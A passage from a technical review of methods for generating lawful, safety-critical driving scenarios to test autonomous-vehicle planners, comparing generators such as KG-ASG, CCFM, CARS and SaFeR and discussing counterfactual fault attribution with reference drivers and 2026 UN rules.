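The shift is largest where the model is least certain. In a standard diffusion model, the variance shrinks as the noise disappears, so a rule can change the trajectory a lot in the early steps but very little in the last ones. The last steps may therefore leave a violation in place, and CTG has no final test that rejects such a trajectory. CTG was designed to let users steer simulated traffic, not to attack a planner. *Language-Guided Traffic Simulation via Scene-Level Diffusion* (2023) introduced a successor, CTG++, which derives the penalty from a user's request and generates all the vehicles in a scene together.

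In November 2026, Zeng, Zhang and colleagues tested the published CTG++ guidance as an attack generator in *Generating Safety-Critical Driving Scenarios from Role-Typed Signal Temporal Logic Specifications*. The guidance produced valid scenarios in 1 of 100 cut-in cases and 27 of 100 cases where the car ahead braked. CTG++ guides every car in the scene, including the ego vehicle, and in all 500 outputs the ego vehicle reacted before the attack had become visible.

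Zeng and colleagues also tried to improve a conventional weighted sum by multiplying the weight of any unmet term by four after each round. The share of valid scenarios did not improve overall. It rose on nuScenes but fell by 7 to 8 percentage points on CommonRoad, where the heavier weights caused more collisions with third parties. They attribute this to the weighted sum having no order of priority between the attack and the ego vehicle's defence, so the schedule strengthens both together.

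### Filters and the KG-ASG figures

A filter needs something to choose from. In *KG-ASG*, a prediction model proposes 32 future trajectories for an opposing car in a scene from Waymo's recordings. A language model trained on types of crash picks the car that should cause the conflict and up to two supporting cars. A rule checker then tests each trajectory in four ways:

- the car stays on the drivable road and respects the lane layout;
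- it obeys traffic signals and right of way;
- its speed, acceleration and jerk stay within limits;
- it does not endanger the other cars around it.

A trajectory that fails any test is rejected, however dangerous it would be for the ego vehicle. In the whole scene, at most one attacker may hit the ego vehicle, and it must be the car chosen to cause the conflict. Without this condition, crashes become hard to interpret. When the researchers removed the language model's guidance but allowed the same number of cars, 93.0% of attacks succeeded, but 43.6% of the scenes contained multiple collisions, compared with none for the full system.

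The one-collider condition makes it clear which car's motion to examine, but it isn't a traffic rule. The supporting cars are there to limit the ego vehicle's room for escape, which they can do without touching it. KG-ASG does not test whether a better driver in the ego vehicle's place could have avoided the crash.

The abstract of *KG-ASG* gives a success rate of 92.60%, and 92.40% under joint rule and physical constraints. This looks as if the constraints cost almost nothing, but the 92.60% already includes the traffic-rule checks. With no constraints the rate was 96.20%, so the joint cost is 3.8 percentage points:

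| Checks in force | Attacks that succeeded | Left the road | Broke a signal rule | Exceeded the acceleration limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 96.2% | 7.4% | 3.6% | 58.8% |
| Traffic rules only | 92.6% | 0.8% | 0.0% | 89.8% |
| Physical limits only | 84.4% | 0.2% | 0.9% | 13.0% |
| Both | 92.4% | 0.2% | 0.0% | 13.0% |

Some of these numbers are inconsistent with a pure filter. With the physical limits in force, 13.0% of attacks still exceeded the acceleration limit and 19.4% exceeded the sideways acceleration limit. A strict filter would leave no violations, so the checker and the measurement probably use different thresholds. Adding the traffic rules to the physical limits also raised success from 84.4% to 92.4%. A filter can only remove candidates, so an increase of that size is hard to explain unless the two settings differed in some other way.

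The table has no column for right of way either. The paper names right of way among its tests but gives no formula for it, and its library of crash types lists failure to yield as a typical trigger. The 92.4% is therefore the success rate of attacks that passed this particular checker, and it might be considerably lower under the German intersection formulas.

A bigger qualification is that the ego vehicle in these tests replayed its recorded path and could not brake or swerve. *KG-ASG* also reports tests on 500 scenes in which the ego vehicle reacted:

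| Controller of the ego vehicle | Success at the first attempt | Success with up to five retries |
|---|---|---|
| Intelligent Driver Model (a rule-based car-following model) | 47.4% | 55.4% |
| "Cruise" | 44.6% | 51.8% |
| "Expert" | 39.0% | 53.0% |

About half of the attacks that work on a replay fail against a vehicle that reacts. On a retry, the generator uses the path the ego vehicle drove as its new target and adjusts the attack to how the vehicle escaped, for example by braking early. The rule checks apply throughout. The "Expert" controller resisted attacks best at first but lost most of its advantage once the generator could adapt to it.

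### Correcting a trajectory during generation

If only a few in a thousand candidates are both lawful and dangerous, filtering wastes nearly all the computation. Correction instead moves an unsuitable candidate to the nearest trajectory that meets the conditions.

Li, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *CCFM*, do this with *flow matching*, a relative of diffusion. The model starts with random noise and moves it in small steps towards a realistic sequence of accelerations and turning rates. After each step, CCFM looks for the nearest sequence that satisfies a set of equations, using derivatives of the vehicle model. It then mixes the result with the original noise:

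```
sequence  =  λ × (nearest sequence that satisfies the equations)
             + (1 − λ) × (original noise)
```

The number λ rises from 0 to 1 during generation. Early corrections are weak, so the model can still shape the trajectory into realistic driving. The correction applies in full in the last step.

CCFM enforces the crash as a hard constraint and traffic law only as a soft penalty. Its equations fix the point of contact, the angle between the cars and the severity of the impact, with separate sets for rear-end, side, cut-in and head-on crashes. CCFM considers legality earlier, when it chooses an attacker and a type of crash using a weighted sum of three scores: legality, how close the car is, and how well its position suits the crash. In a head-on crash, one car is normally on the wrong side of the road, and nothing in the equations prevents that car from being the attacker.

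On nuScenes, the model produced a collision in 8.2% of scenes without guidance, 10.2% with a soft penalty and 46.4% with CCFM's correction. But the soft penalty was copied from an earlier generator, SAFE-SIM, which itself reached 25.8% in the same simulator. The correction therefore produced collisions nearly twice as often as a good soft penalty, rather than four and a half times as often. The attacker left the road in 10.0% of CCFM's scenes, compared with 8.7% of SAFE-SIM's.

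The equations hold exactly at the last step, but more than half the scenes had no crash. CCFM aims at the ego vehicle's predicted position, but the ego vehicle replans twice a second. Some corrections also have no solution on the given road. Against a planner with explicit collision avoidance, the crash rate fell to 36.1%. Li and colleagues do not separate avoidable crashes from unavoidable ones.

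Using the same idea for traffic rules is harder, because a rule usually offers several ways to comply. A driver can satisfy a stop-sign rule by stopping for long enough and then crossing, or by never crossing the line at all. Lin and colleagues built a repair method for this problem. It is for the ego vehicle, whose planned trajectory it checks and mends while the vehicle is driving:

1. A monitor finds the moment at which the plan would break a rule.
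2. A logic solver lists the ways in which the rule could still hold and tries the one that seems easiest to achieve. For the stop sign, this might be "the line stays ahead of the car".
3. The method estimates the latest moment at which the car could leave its plan and still comply, by testing simple manoeuvres such as full braking or full steering.
4. It calculates which positions and speeds the car could reach from then on while complying. If there are none, it returns to step 2 and tries another way.
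5. It finds the best trajectory within those limits.

If no way of complying yields a repair, the method reports that none exists. This can be wrong because the solver assumes that the car complies in the same way for the whole period. It misses trajectories that switch between ways, though Lin and colleagues consider such switches uncommon over a few seconds.

An attack generator could pass its unlawful trajectories through a repair like this. The repaired trajectories would obey the rules, but the repair optimises an objective such as comfort without accounting for the attack. If the danger came from speeding, the repair would probably remove it. The generator would then have to search again among lawful trajectories, which is close to synthesis.

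### Synthesis from a formal specification

Synthesis starts with the conditions and constructs a trajectory that satisfies them. Zeng and colleagues describe one such line of work from the Technical University of Munich. In *Synthesizing Traffic Scenarios from Formal Specifications for Testing Automated Vehicles* (2020), Klischat and Althoff represent a scenario as a sequence of scenes, each a set of statements such as "car A is in this section of lane" or "car A is behind car B". They then solve one optimisation problem to find all the vehicles' trajectories.

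The problem is a *mixed-integer quadratic program*. Positions and speeds are real numbers, while choices such as "left lane or right lane at this moment" are variables that can only be 0 or 1. If the solver finds a solution, the trajectories satisfy the specification. If it proves that no solution exists, the specification cannot be met on that road, which neither a penalty nor a filter can show. One lane choice every tenth of a second for five seconds makes 50 yes-or-no variables for a single car, and Lin and colleagues point out that such programs scale badly as the number of these variables grows.

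Finkeldei and Althoff (2023) removed those variables with *reachability analysis*, which calculates every state a vehicle could be in at each moment. The method works out which of these states meet the specification and looks for a trajectory inside them, so a solver doesn't have to choose a lane at every step. It also accepts nonlinear conditions, which many traffic rules need. For example, the safe-distance rule for German motorways contains the squares of both cars' speeds.

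Kochdumper and Bak (2023), in *Fully Automated Verification of Linear Time-Invariant Systems against Signal Temporal Logic Specifications*, illustrate a legal reachable set with a car that travels at about 30 m/s and can accelerate at up to 9 m/s² in any direction. A no-passing sign forbids the car from being more than 2 m to the left once it has gone 22 m. Simply calculating everywhere the car could be and removing the forbidden area would keep states from which a violation is already inevitable.

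For example, suppose the car accelerates left as hard as it can for 0.6 seconds. It is then 18 m forward and 1.6 m to the left, which is legal, but it is moving sideways at 5.4 m/s. Even if it now accelerates right as hard as it can, it will be about 2.3 m to the left at the 22 m mark. Kochdumper and Bak remove such states as well, so the remaining region is smaller and still contains every legal manoeuvre.

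They use the region to predict what other drivers might lawfully do, so that an autonomous vehicle can plan around it. For a tester, the same region would contain every lawful attack. The region is an *over-approximation*, so it may also include a few trajectories that break a rule. Including them is safe for a vehicle trying to avoid other cars, but an attack generator would need to check each trajectory it took from the region.

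Klischat and Althoff came closest to a rule-respecting attack in *Falsifying Motion Plans of Autonomous Vehicles with Abstractly Specified Traffic Scenarios* (2023), which takes sets of trajectories that meet a specification and searches them for ones that make the vehicle under test fail. *Scenario Factory 2.0* (Finkeldei, Thees and colleagues, 2025) combines these methods in one pipeline for CommonRoad, along with earlier methods that make recorded scenes more critical by changing how the other cars move. Some of these earlier methods measure danger by how little drivable space the ego vehicle has left, so the result does not depend on a particular planner.

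A formal specification doesn't describe how people drive, so synthesis produces human-like motion only if human likeness is added as a condition or a cost term. Synthesis also can't guarantee in advance that a trajectory will comply with a rule that depends on the ego vehicle's response, such as the German intersection rule against making another car brake.

### Lead-vehicle braking, step by step

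Zeng and colleagues combine elements of all four approaches. They take a scene from CTG++ or a planner, adjust it with a penalty-like optimisation, and accept the result only if it passes an exact check of the specification. One of their main examples is a car that brakes in front of the ego vehicle.

The specification is a set of STL clauses. Each clause has an *owner*, which is the only vehicle the clause may change, and a list of vehicles it may observe. The owner and the list both address a fault in earlier generators. Suppose one clause makes the lead car brake dangerously and another requires the ego vehicle to stay clear of it. If a single optimisation handles both clauses, the easiest way to keep the cars apart may be to move the lead car forward, which cancels the attack. When the ego vehicle owns the second clause, only the ego vehicle can move to satisfy it.

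The generator works through the scene in a fixed order:

1. **The attack.** The solver changes the lead car's motion as little as possible until an ego vehicle that kept to its original path would hit it.
2. **The onset.** The attack becomes observable when the lead car starts to brake harder than 2 m/s² and keeps this up for 0.4 seconds. If that never happens, the generator rejects the scene.
3. **The response.** The ego vehicle keeps to its original path until 0.6 seconds after the onset. From then on, the solver looks for the smallest change that keeps it clear of the lead car, in its lane and on the road.
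4. **The monitor.** The program evaluates every clause exactly and accepts the scene only if all of them hold.

In an invented example, the ego vehicle follows 12 m behind a lead car, both travelling at 15 m/s. One second into the scene, the lead car brakes at 4 m/s² for one second and slows to 11 m/s. If the ego vehicle did nothing, it would hit the lead car at 4.5 seconds, so the attack counts. The ego vehicle may respond from 1.6 seconds, 0.6 seconds after the onset. Braking at about 0.7 m/s² is then enough to avoid the crash.

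The order matters because the attack clause describes what would happen to an ego vehicle that did not react. If the solver moved both vehicles together, the ego vehicle would already be escaping, and the attacker would have to brake earlier and harder to threaten it.

Because the STL robustness value depends only on the worst moment, Zeng and colleagues replace the minimum and maximum in its definition with smooth versions that take every moment into account:

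```
smooth min  =  −ζ · log( sum of exp(−v/ζ) )            with ζ = 0.1
smooth max  =  average of the values v, weighted by exp(v/ζ)
```

For the values 0.2 and 0.3, the smooth minimum is about 0.17 and the smooth maximum about 0.27. These smooth results are always below the exact ones, here 0.2 and 0.3, so if the smooth value of a clause is at least zero, the exact value is too, and the monitor will accept that clause. A more common smooth maximum lies above the exact one, which would let the solver stop at a trajectory that the monitor then rejects.

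The solver penalises each clause until it holds with a margin of 0.1. If the monitor still finds a violation, the solver multiplies that clause's penalty by four and tries again, for up to four rounds. If a violation remains after that, the solver restarts from the best of 585 standard manoeuvres. The penalties remain soft, but acceptance of a scene depends only on the monitor's result.

### Which clauses are traffic rules

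Most of the attacker's clauses in this specification define the scenario, and few have anything to do with traffic law:

| What the clause requires of the lead car | Function |
|---|---|
| Brake harder than 3.5 m/s² for one second, so that an ego vehicle that did not react would hit it | Defines the attack |
| Do not brake during the first moments | Defines the scenario |
| Stay within 0.8 m of the centre of the ego vehicle's lane | Defines the scenario, and overlaps with lane-keeping rules |
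| Stay on the road | Traffic rule |
| Stay at least 0.3 m from all other road users | Basic duty of care, which also keeps the scene easy to interpret |
| Brake harder than 2 m/s² for 0.4 seconds | Sets the time of the onset |

The specification contains no speed limit, no rule on traffic lights or right of way, and no requirement that the lead car have a reason to brake. The attack clause requires much harder braking than the 2 m/s² that the German motorway formulas allow on an open road. Even without that clause, a lead car that obeyed the German limit on an open road could never produce an onset, so the generator would reject every lawful version of the scene. The scenario can be lawful only if the lead car has a reason to brake, such as traffic ahead of it.

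The cut-in specification comes closer to a traffic rule. When the attacker enters the ego vehicle's path, it must leave enough room, by a simplified RSS distance, for the ego vehicle to stop by braking at 4.5 m/s². If both cars travel at 20 m/s, the required gap is 16 m. The 25 m cut-in from the earlier comparison would pass, although it failed the German half-speedometer rule. Zeng and colleagues call this clause "avoidable" and include it to be fair to the ego vehicle, not to make the cut-in legal. After the cut-in, the attacker must close the gap until the ego vehicle, if it has not reacted, would be too close even if it could brake at 8 m/s².

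A tester could add real traffic rules as further clauses assigned to the attacker. A speed limit would be easy to add, since the language already has a term for speed. Traffic-light rules would need signal data, which these scenes lack. Adding the German rule on abrupt braking to the lead-car specification would make the specification contradictory on an open road. The solver would then return no scenario, because it doesn't rank the clauses or drop any of them.

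### How often the method produces a valid scenario

Zeng and colleagues counted successes with separate judging programs, which share no code with the specification, rather than with their own monitor. For a scene to be valid, the ego vehicle had to face a real threat after an observable onset and be able to avoid a collision, and the attacker had to stay on the road and clear of third parties. The programs did not check any other traffic rule, so a valid scene was not necessarily lawful.

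The comparison covered 400 attempts, 100 for each type of scenario on each dataset. The main baseline was a weighted sum that the researchers tuned separately for each type, whereas their own method used one set of parameters throughout. These are the shares of valid scenarios:

| Method | CommonRoad, cut-in | CommonRoad, braking | nuScenes, cut-in | nuScenes, braking | All |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
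| Tuned weighted sum | 38% | 62% | 63% | 67% | 57% |
| Full method | 52% | 90% | 69% | 73% | 71% |
| Full method, but clauses can move either vehicle | 4% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 1% |
| Full method, but both vehicles solved together | 43% | 85% | 65% | 70% | 66% |

Ownership makes by far the biggest difference. Without it, the solver kept moving the attacker out of the way, and almost no valid scenarios remained. Solving for both vehicles together lowered the share of valid scenarios by only 5 percentage points, but in 41% of those cut-ins the attacker drove so aggressively that it would have hit an ego vehicle that didn't react, although the specification requires only an unsafe gap.

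The judges agreed with the monitor on 203 of the 204 scenes it accepted. It also rejected 81 scenes that the judges considered valid. A tester who uses only accepted scenes therefore gets very few invalid ones but loses more than a quarter of the valid ones. The weighted sum does not mark its outputs as accepted or rejected, and 43% of them were invalid.

Many of the braking scenes were easy because the solver looks for the smallest change that creates a threat. On nuScenes, the median scene required the ego vehicle to brake at only 0.5 m/s². Zeng and colleagues therefore added a condition that the lead car must brake to a stop and leave the ego vehicle needing more than 4 m/s² to stop behind it. The median required braking rose to 2.0 m/s², and the share of valid scenarios fell from 73% to 64%. On the 64 cases that remained, the learned planner Flow Planner failed in 42% of the harder scenes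 and 13% of the original ones.

The results are weaker for other scenario types. With hand-written specifications, the method produced valid scenarios of an oncoming car turning across the ego vehicle's path in 13% of attempts on nuScenes and at most 2% on CommonRoad. For pedestrians crossing the road, the rate was 15%.

The researchers also had language models draft specifications from short descriptions of crash types. A type checker returned errors to the model, for example when a clause let the ego vehicle react before the onset. The US road safety regulator lists 37 types of situation that lead to crashes, and 16 of them can be expressed with the vehicles and maps in the public data. The system produced at least one valid scenario for 11 of those 16, and these 11 account for 46.9% of all crashes in the regulator's statistics.

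This coverage is thin. By the counts given for each type, 38 of 304 attempts succeeded, or one in eight, and four of the 11 types succeeded only once. Most types had no success on CommonRoad. In a related experiment with six language models, 543 attempts failed at the solver, and in 408 of them the solver could not satisfy a clause about staying on the road. Typically, the draft required a crossing or turning attacker to stay on the ego vehicle's road from the start, which is impossible for a car arriving from a side street. This badly written version of a simple traffic rule excluded legal manoeuvres.

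## Deciding whether the planner was at fault

A lawful attacker can cause a crash that no driver could have prevented. The van described earlier, which changes lane late to pass a broken-down car, leaves the ego vehicle too little room to stop. A better planner would have hit the broken-down car too, so a tester learns nothing about the planner from the crash. Tuncali and Fainekos (2019), in *Rapidly-exploring Random Trees-based Test Generation for Autonomous Vehicles*, recognised this early and aimed their search at near misses and collisions that the vehicle could almost have avoided. *Rigorous Simulation-based Testing for Autonomous Driving Systems* (2024) argues that a test can show the software was responsible for a failure only by showing that the software could have avoided it under real-life conditions.

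A common shortcut is to assign fault by how the cars collided. *Beyond Self-Play and Scale* (2026) uses such rules from nuPlan, a planning benchmark built on recorded driving. The ego vehicle is at fault if it hits a stationary car or a car ahead, but not if it is stationary or is hit from behind. It is at fault for a side collision only if it was changing lanes, and always at fault for hitting a pedestrian or cyclist.

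These rules are quick to apply, but they ignore how the cars got into that position. If an attacker cuts in 3 m ahead and brakes hard, the ego vehicle counts as at fault for hitting it, although it had no room to stop. If the ego vehicle stops for no reason on a motorway and a lorry hits it from behind, the ego vehicle counts as blameless.

### The counterfactual test

The alternative is to ask what a different driver would have done. Xiao and colleagues define the test as follows:

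1. Run the simulation with the planner in control and record a crash.
2. Keep the attacker's trajectory exactly as it was.
3. Run the scene again with a *reference driver* controlling the ego vehicle.
4. Attribute the crash to the planner only if the reference driver avoids it.

When the attacker's trajectory is fixed, only the ego vehicle's response can explain a different outcome. However, the attacker does not react to the reference driver, whereas in a closed loop it might brake too if the reference driver braked earlier. The test therefore shows whether the ego vehicle could have avoided this particular crash, but not whether the reference driver would have avoided a crash with an attacker that could react.

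The reference driver must be independent of the planner. Tran, Riviere and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Reference Benchmarks with Avoidability Criteria for Evaluating Autonomous Driving Systems*, criticise an earlier definition under which a collision is avoidable if changing the weights in the planner's cost function would have prevented it. If the fault lies in perception or in the planner's logic, changing the weights may not prevent the collision, so it would count as unavoidable and the planner would not be blamed. The definition also can't be applied to software without such weights.

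### Careful and competent drivers

UN Regulation 157 covers automated lane keeping systems, which hold a car in its lane and control its speed. Its benchmark is a careful and competent human driver, and researchers use several computable models of that driver.

Xiao and colleagues take the *fuzzy safety model* (FSM) from the regulation as their main reference. "Fuzzy" means that the model grades danger on a scale from 0 to 1 instead of calling a gap safe or unsafe. It calculates two scores:

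- The *proactive* score (PFS) rises as the ego vehicle loses the ability to stop safely if the other car brakes at 7 m/s².
- The *critical* score (CFS) rises as a collision becomes imminent given how the cars are moving now.

The scores determine how hard the reference driver brakes, in m/s²:

```
if CFS > 0:    braking  =  4 + 2 × CFS
if CFS = 0:    braking  =  4 × PFS
```

In the model, comfortable braking is 4 m/s² and maximum braking is 6 m/s². The ego vehicle begins to slow 0.75 s after the model first triggers braking, and its deceleration then grows by at most 12.65 m/s² each second. In a cut-in, the model reacts only if the other car is ahead, slower, moving sideways towards the ego vehicle and likely to enter the ego vehicle's path before the ego vehicle has passed.

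The Japan Automobile Manufacturers Association (JAMA) has published another model of a careful driver. As Tran and colleagues describe it, the driver notices a cut-in once the other car has moved 0.375 m sideways, takes 0.4 s to decide to brake and another 0.75 s to start braking. Braking then builds up over 0.6 s to 7.6 m/s².

To use RSS, the safe-distance formula described earlier, as a reference, a tester assumes that the ego vehicle responds within the RSS response time and then brakes at the modest rate in the formula. The tester has to add this assumption because RSS does not model a driver.

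### Three verdicts on one cut-in

These drivers can disagree. Suppose the ego vehicle travels at 20 m/s and the attacker at a steady 10 m/s in the next lane, 23 m ahead and 1.5 m to the side. The attacker starts moving into the ego vehicle's lane at 1 m/s. The RSS calculation uses the earlier values of 0.5 s response time and 4 m/s² braking, and assumes constant speed during the response.

| Reference driver | Starts braking after | Hardest braking | Outcome |
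|---|---|---|---|
| Fuzzy safety model | 0.75 s | 4 m/s² | Avoids contact by 1.4 m |
| Japanese model | 1.53 s | 7.6 m/s² | Hits the attacker at a relative speed of 5 m/s |
| RSS | 0.5 s | 4 m/s² | Avoids contact by 5.5 m |

The Japanese driver brakes almost twice as hard as the others but starts too late to avoid a crash. If a planner crashed here, a tester would blame it under the fuzzy model and RSS but excuse it under the Japanese model. The verdict also depends on the parameters, because the RSS driver would crash too if its response time were 1.2 s.

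Xiao and colleagues applied all three references to 408 generated crashes. The references disagreed on 24% of them, so the verdict in those cases depends on the choice of reference. All three avoided the crash in 73.8% of cases and none did in 2.2%. The fuzzy model could not avoid 11.3% of the crashes, the Japanese model 20.3% and RSS 2.9%.

### The UN rules in 2026

Regulation 157 covers only lane keeping. On 24 June 2026, the UN's vehicle standards forum adopted the first global rules for fully automated driving systems. WAM's *New global rules clear road for driverless vehicles* (2026) reports that these systems must perform at least as well as a competent human driver. Manufacturers must also show through simulation, track tests and road trials that the systems comply with traffic rules. GlobalAutoRegs (2026) lists the new UN Regulation as number 185.

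The forum adopted the same rules under two treaties. Parties to the 1958 agreement will accept vehicles approved in one another's countries, according to *First global rules adopted for self-driving cars*, an agency report in The Korea Herald. The United States, Canada and China voted under a 1998 agreement that has no such provision.

Reports differ on when the rules take effect. WAM gave a date about a month after adoption, while the secretary of the responsible UN working party told the agency that he expected January 2027. Under the 1958 agreement, countries normally have about six months to object to a new regulation, which fits the later date better.

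The legal standard of a "competent human driver" doesn't specify the reaction time and braking limit that a simulator needs. The fuzzy model supplies these for car-following and cut-ins on motorways, but it has no rules for pedestrian crossings or junctions. Fully automated vehicles will need reference drivers for those situations too.

### How CARS generates its crashes

The 408 crashes came from CARS, the generator that Xiao and colleagues built around attribution. It has four parts.

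The car that poses the greatest threat can change as traffic moves. To choose the attacker, CARS scores every nearby car ten times a second on 13 features, including distance, closing speed and time to collision. A new car becomes the attacker only after scoring highest for five steps in a row, so a brief spike in its score doesn't cause a switch. The attacker changed in 12% to 16% of runs.

A diffusion model, trained first on recorded traffic, proposes the attacker's acceleration and turning rate for the next two seconds. For each step it predicts a mixture of eight bell curves (Gaussians) instead of one. A driver approaching a gap might speed up or brake, and a mixture can represent both options, whereas a single bell curve could center on an average that few drivers would choose.

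Reinforcement learning then trains the model to attack in closed loop. The attacker receives a reward for closing in on the ego vehicle lengthwise and sideways, a bonus for a collision, and a small penalty for time.

The counterfactual test of a crash keeps the ego vehicle on its original path and lets the reference driver control only its braking.

The paper describes responsibility attribution as part of the generation process, but no term in the published reward depends on a reference driver. CARS learns to cause collisions, and the attribution test sorts them afterwards. The high share of avoidable crashes must therefore have another cause, probably the gentle motion that the diffusion model learned. The attacker's peak acceleration averaged 2.26 m/s² in CARS and 6.12 m/s² in STRIVE, an earlier generator with a learned traffic prior.

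### What the CARS comparison supports

Xiao and colleagues tested CARS against three other generators on nuScenes. SafeSim is the diffusion-based generator mentioned earlier as SAFE-SIM. The third is a simple interception rule inspired by CAT, a method for training planners on generated attacks. The percentages under each reference are the shares of crashes that the reference driver avoided:

| Generator and setting | Fuzzy model | Japanese model | RSS | Time steps in which the attacker exceeded physical limits | Crashes avoided by the fuzzy model |
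|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| STRIVE | 7.3% | 5.8% | 6.1% | 36.39% | 30 |
| SafeSim | 44.8% | 44.8% | 44.8% | 12.94% | 13 |
| CAT-like rule | 21.1% | 36.4% | 15.0% | 73.08% | 121 |
| CARS with a single bell curve | 45.2% | 35.5% | 53.2% | 27.40% | 28 |
| CARS | 88.7% | 79.7% | 97.1% | 0.04% | 362 |
| CARS, Chinese highways | 76.4% | 63.8% | 80.9% | 0.00% | 359 |
| CARS, German roundabout | 57.5% | 52.0% | 70.7% | 2.32% | 533 |

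CARS was not retrained for the Chinese and German recordings. It also kept its fuzzy-model score, at 86.0% and 87.8%, when the researchers replaced the planner under test with two others. The version with a single bell curve had the same reward but only half the attributable share, which is further evidence that something other than the reward makes the crashes avoidable.

The gap between CARS and the other methods is large, but the other methods' figures are weak estimates of what they can do. SafeSim's 44.8% is 13 crashes out of about 29, so its true rate could plausibly be anywhere from roughly 28% to 62%. The comparison used a CAT-like rule instead of CAT itself, and that rule usually moved the attacker in ways that a real car could not follow. The CARS team also ran every method through its own pipeline, with a planner that CARS had trained against.

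The STRIVE paper reports a way to avoid 86.8% of the crashes its method caused, compared with 7.3% here. It used a different planner, and its search for an escape allowed steering and used the attacker's whole future path. The fuzzy model can only brake, and it reacts to what has already happened. The change of reference driver may therefore explain much of the difference, but the two experiments differ in too many ways to say how much.

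The restriction to braking also affects the roundabout result. Cars there often meet at an angle, and braking along a fixed path may leave the ego vehicle in the way when a small swerve would have avoided the crash. Xiao and colleagues say their attribution is strongest for conflicts along the direction of travel.

They also argue that 88.7% is a lower bound on the share of crashes that some driver could have avoided. Any crash the fuzzy model avoids was avoidable, and a driver might have escaped others by braking differently or by doing something other than braking. The reasoning is sound if the simulated driver stays within the braking limits of a real car, but the published replay equation doesn't ensure this. It subtracts the reference driver's braking from the planner's recorded speed, which already reflects any braking by the planner, so the two decelerations can add up. If the planner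 was already braking at 3 m/s² and the model called for 6, the replayed car would slow at 9 m/s². The size of this effect depends on how often the planner was braking before a crash.

CARS does not require the attacker to obey traffic rules either. Its reward contains no traffic rule, and its example crashes include one in which the attacker drifts across a lane boundary. If the attacker drifts into the ego vehicle's lane slowly enough for the fuzzy model to brake, the test attributes the crash to the planner, although a court might blame the attacker. To show that a planner failed against a rule-respecting attack, a tester has to apply both the counterfactual test and the traffic formulas to the same trajectory.

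### Rewarding only the victim's mistakes

Another approach puts responsibility directly into the attacker's reward. In *Generating Socially Acceptable Perturbations for Efficient Evaluation of Autonomous Vehicles*, Zhang, Peng and colleagues (2020) trained an attacker on a simulated three-lane motorway. The ego vehicle's planner had learned to drive by reinforcement learning.

When the ego vehicle crashes, rules based on RSS and traffic law determine who was responsible. If both cars were in the same lane, the rear car is at fault. If one car hit another in the lane it was moving into, the car changing lanes is at fault. If both were moving into the middle lane from opposite sides, they share the fault, but the car from the left is mainly responsible because Chinese law requires it to yield.

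The attacker's reward depends on the verdict and on whether the responsible car made a *minimal evasive effort*, meaning that it braked hard or abandoned its lane change:

| Who was mainly responsible | No evasive effort | Evasive effort |
|---|---|---|
| Ego vehicle | +1 | +0.5 |
| Ego vehicle, with shared fault | +0.8 | +0.3 |
| Other car | −1 | −0.5 |
| Other car, with shared fault | −0.8 | −0.3 |

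The attacker therefore gains most from luring the ego vehicle into a crash that it makes no attempt to avoid. In a million runs with ten other cars and no attacker, the ego vehicle was mainly responsible for 51 crashes. With one attacker, the number rose to 1,172. The attacker was the other car in 92% of these, so this method mostly produces crashes that hostile drivers would not want if they valued their own cars.

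The method's judgment of fault is also crude. In 513 of the 1,172 crashes, both cars were moving into the middle lane, which the method's own rules treat as shared fault. The method looks only at the moment just before the crash, so an attacker that has just finished a reckless cut-in counts as an ordinary car in front, and the ego vehicle is blamed for hitting it. A counterfactual test could catch this, because a reference driver would also crash if the cut-in left no room to brake.

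One of the crashes did expose a clear design fault. The ego vehicle had to either hit the car in front or be hit from behind, and it hit the car in front. Its training had penalised all collisions equally, which gave it no incentive to choose the crash that would have been someone else's fault.

### Keeping an escape open

Chen and colleagues prevent unavoidable crashes during generation instead of sorting them out afterwards. Their method, FREA, relies on the *largest feasible region*, which contains every situation from which the ego vehicle could still escape if it drove as well as possible from then on. For each situation they define a value:

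```
V(situation)  =  the lowest, over all ways the ego vehicle could drive,
                 of the worst violation of the safety distance from now on

V ≤ 0            an escape exists
V > 0            no way of driving avoids a violation
```

Nobody can calculate V exactly for busy traffic, so Chen and colleagues estimate it with a neural network trained on simulated drives by different planners. Drives by a single planner would show only the escapes that planner uses. While the ego vehicle remains in the region, the attacker earns a reward for heading towards a point where their paths may conflict. If the attacker has pushed the ego vehicle out, or is about to, training instead favours moves that bring the ego vehicle back in.

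In a simulated CARLA town, the ego vehicle crashed in 5.0% of runs against FREA and in 37.5% against an attacker without the constraint. The constraint lowered the *infeasible ratio*, which measures how often the ego vehicle was outside the estimated feasible region, only from 35.6% to 31.1%. In another town the ratio fell from 51.2% to 27.2%. FREA therefore still often pushed the ego vehicle into positions that were hopeless by its own estimate. Chen and colleagues report that the estimated region changes with the training settings and that their attacker tends to break traffic rules.

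Cui and colleagues use the same kind of region in SaFeR, the generator that considers only the 20 most likely human moves. SaFeR checks whether the ego vehicle could still escape after each move, then picks the one that brings the attacker closest among those that allow an escape. If no move allows an escape, it picks the one with the lowest V, which may steer the scene back to safety.

On Waymo's recordings, their two-stage test, first with a replayed ego vehicle and then with a reacting planner, gave these results:

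| Generator | Crashes against the replay | Scenes the planner survived |
|---|---|---|
| ADV-BMT | 91.5% | 32.4% |
| ReGentS | 73.3% | 51.0% |
| SAFE-SIM | 61.6% | 54.9% |
| FREA | 53.6% | 71.9% |
| SaFeR | 76.1% | 86.5% |

ADV-BMT caused the most crashes, but DiffusionPlanner, the planner used to judge the scenes, survived less than a third of its scenes. Cui and colleagues conclude that most of ADV-BMT's crashes were unavoidable. However, another planner might have survived scenes that DiffusionPlanner did not, so its survival rate is only a lower bound on the avoidable share. The comparison also favours SaFeR, because DiffusionPlanner was one of the two planners whose driving was used to train SaFeR's estimate of the feasible region. SaFeR had therefore learned which situations DiffusionPlanner could escape.

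### Finding the escape

A learned region only estimates whether an escape exists. *A2CoST* (Wang, Xu and colleagues, 2023) looks for the escape itself. A logic program first plans manoeuvres for all the cars on a one-way motorway so that none collide and the ego vehicle reaches a goal, such as overtaking everyone else. Requiring the ego vehicle to reach the goal rules out scenes in which the other cars box it in.

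The planner under test then takes over the ego vehicle. A search varies the timing and strength of the other cars' manoeuvres until the planner crashes. Finally, the method keeps the other cars' movements fixed, returns the ego vehicle to its original sequence of manoeuvres and tries random timings until one avoids a collision.

This drive proves that the crash was avoidable in the simulator, and it can include a lane change, which the fuzzy model cannot make. The method found avoidable crashes with up to five attackers. But like STRIVE's search, it relies on movements known in advance, so a driver reacting in the moment might not have found a way to avoid the crash. Wang and colleagues deliberately leave liability open and require only that the crash be avoidable.

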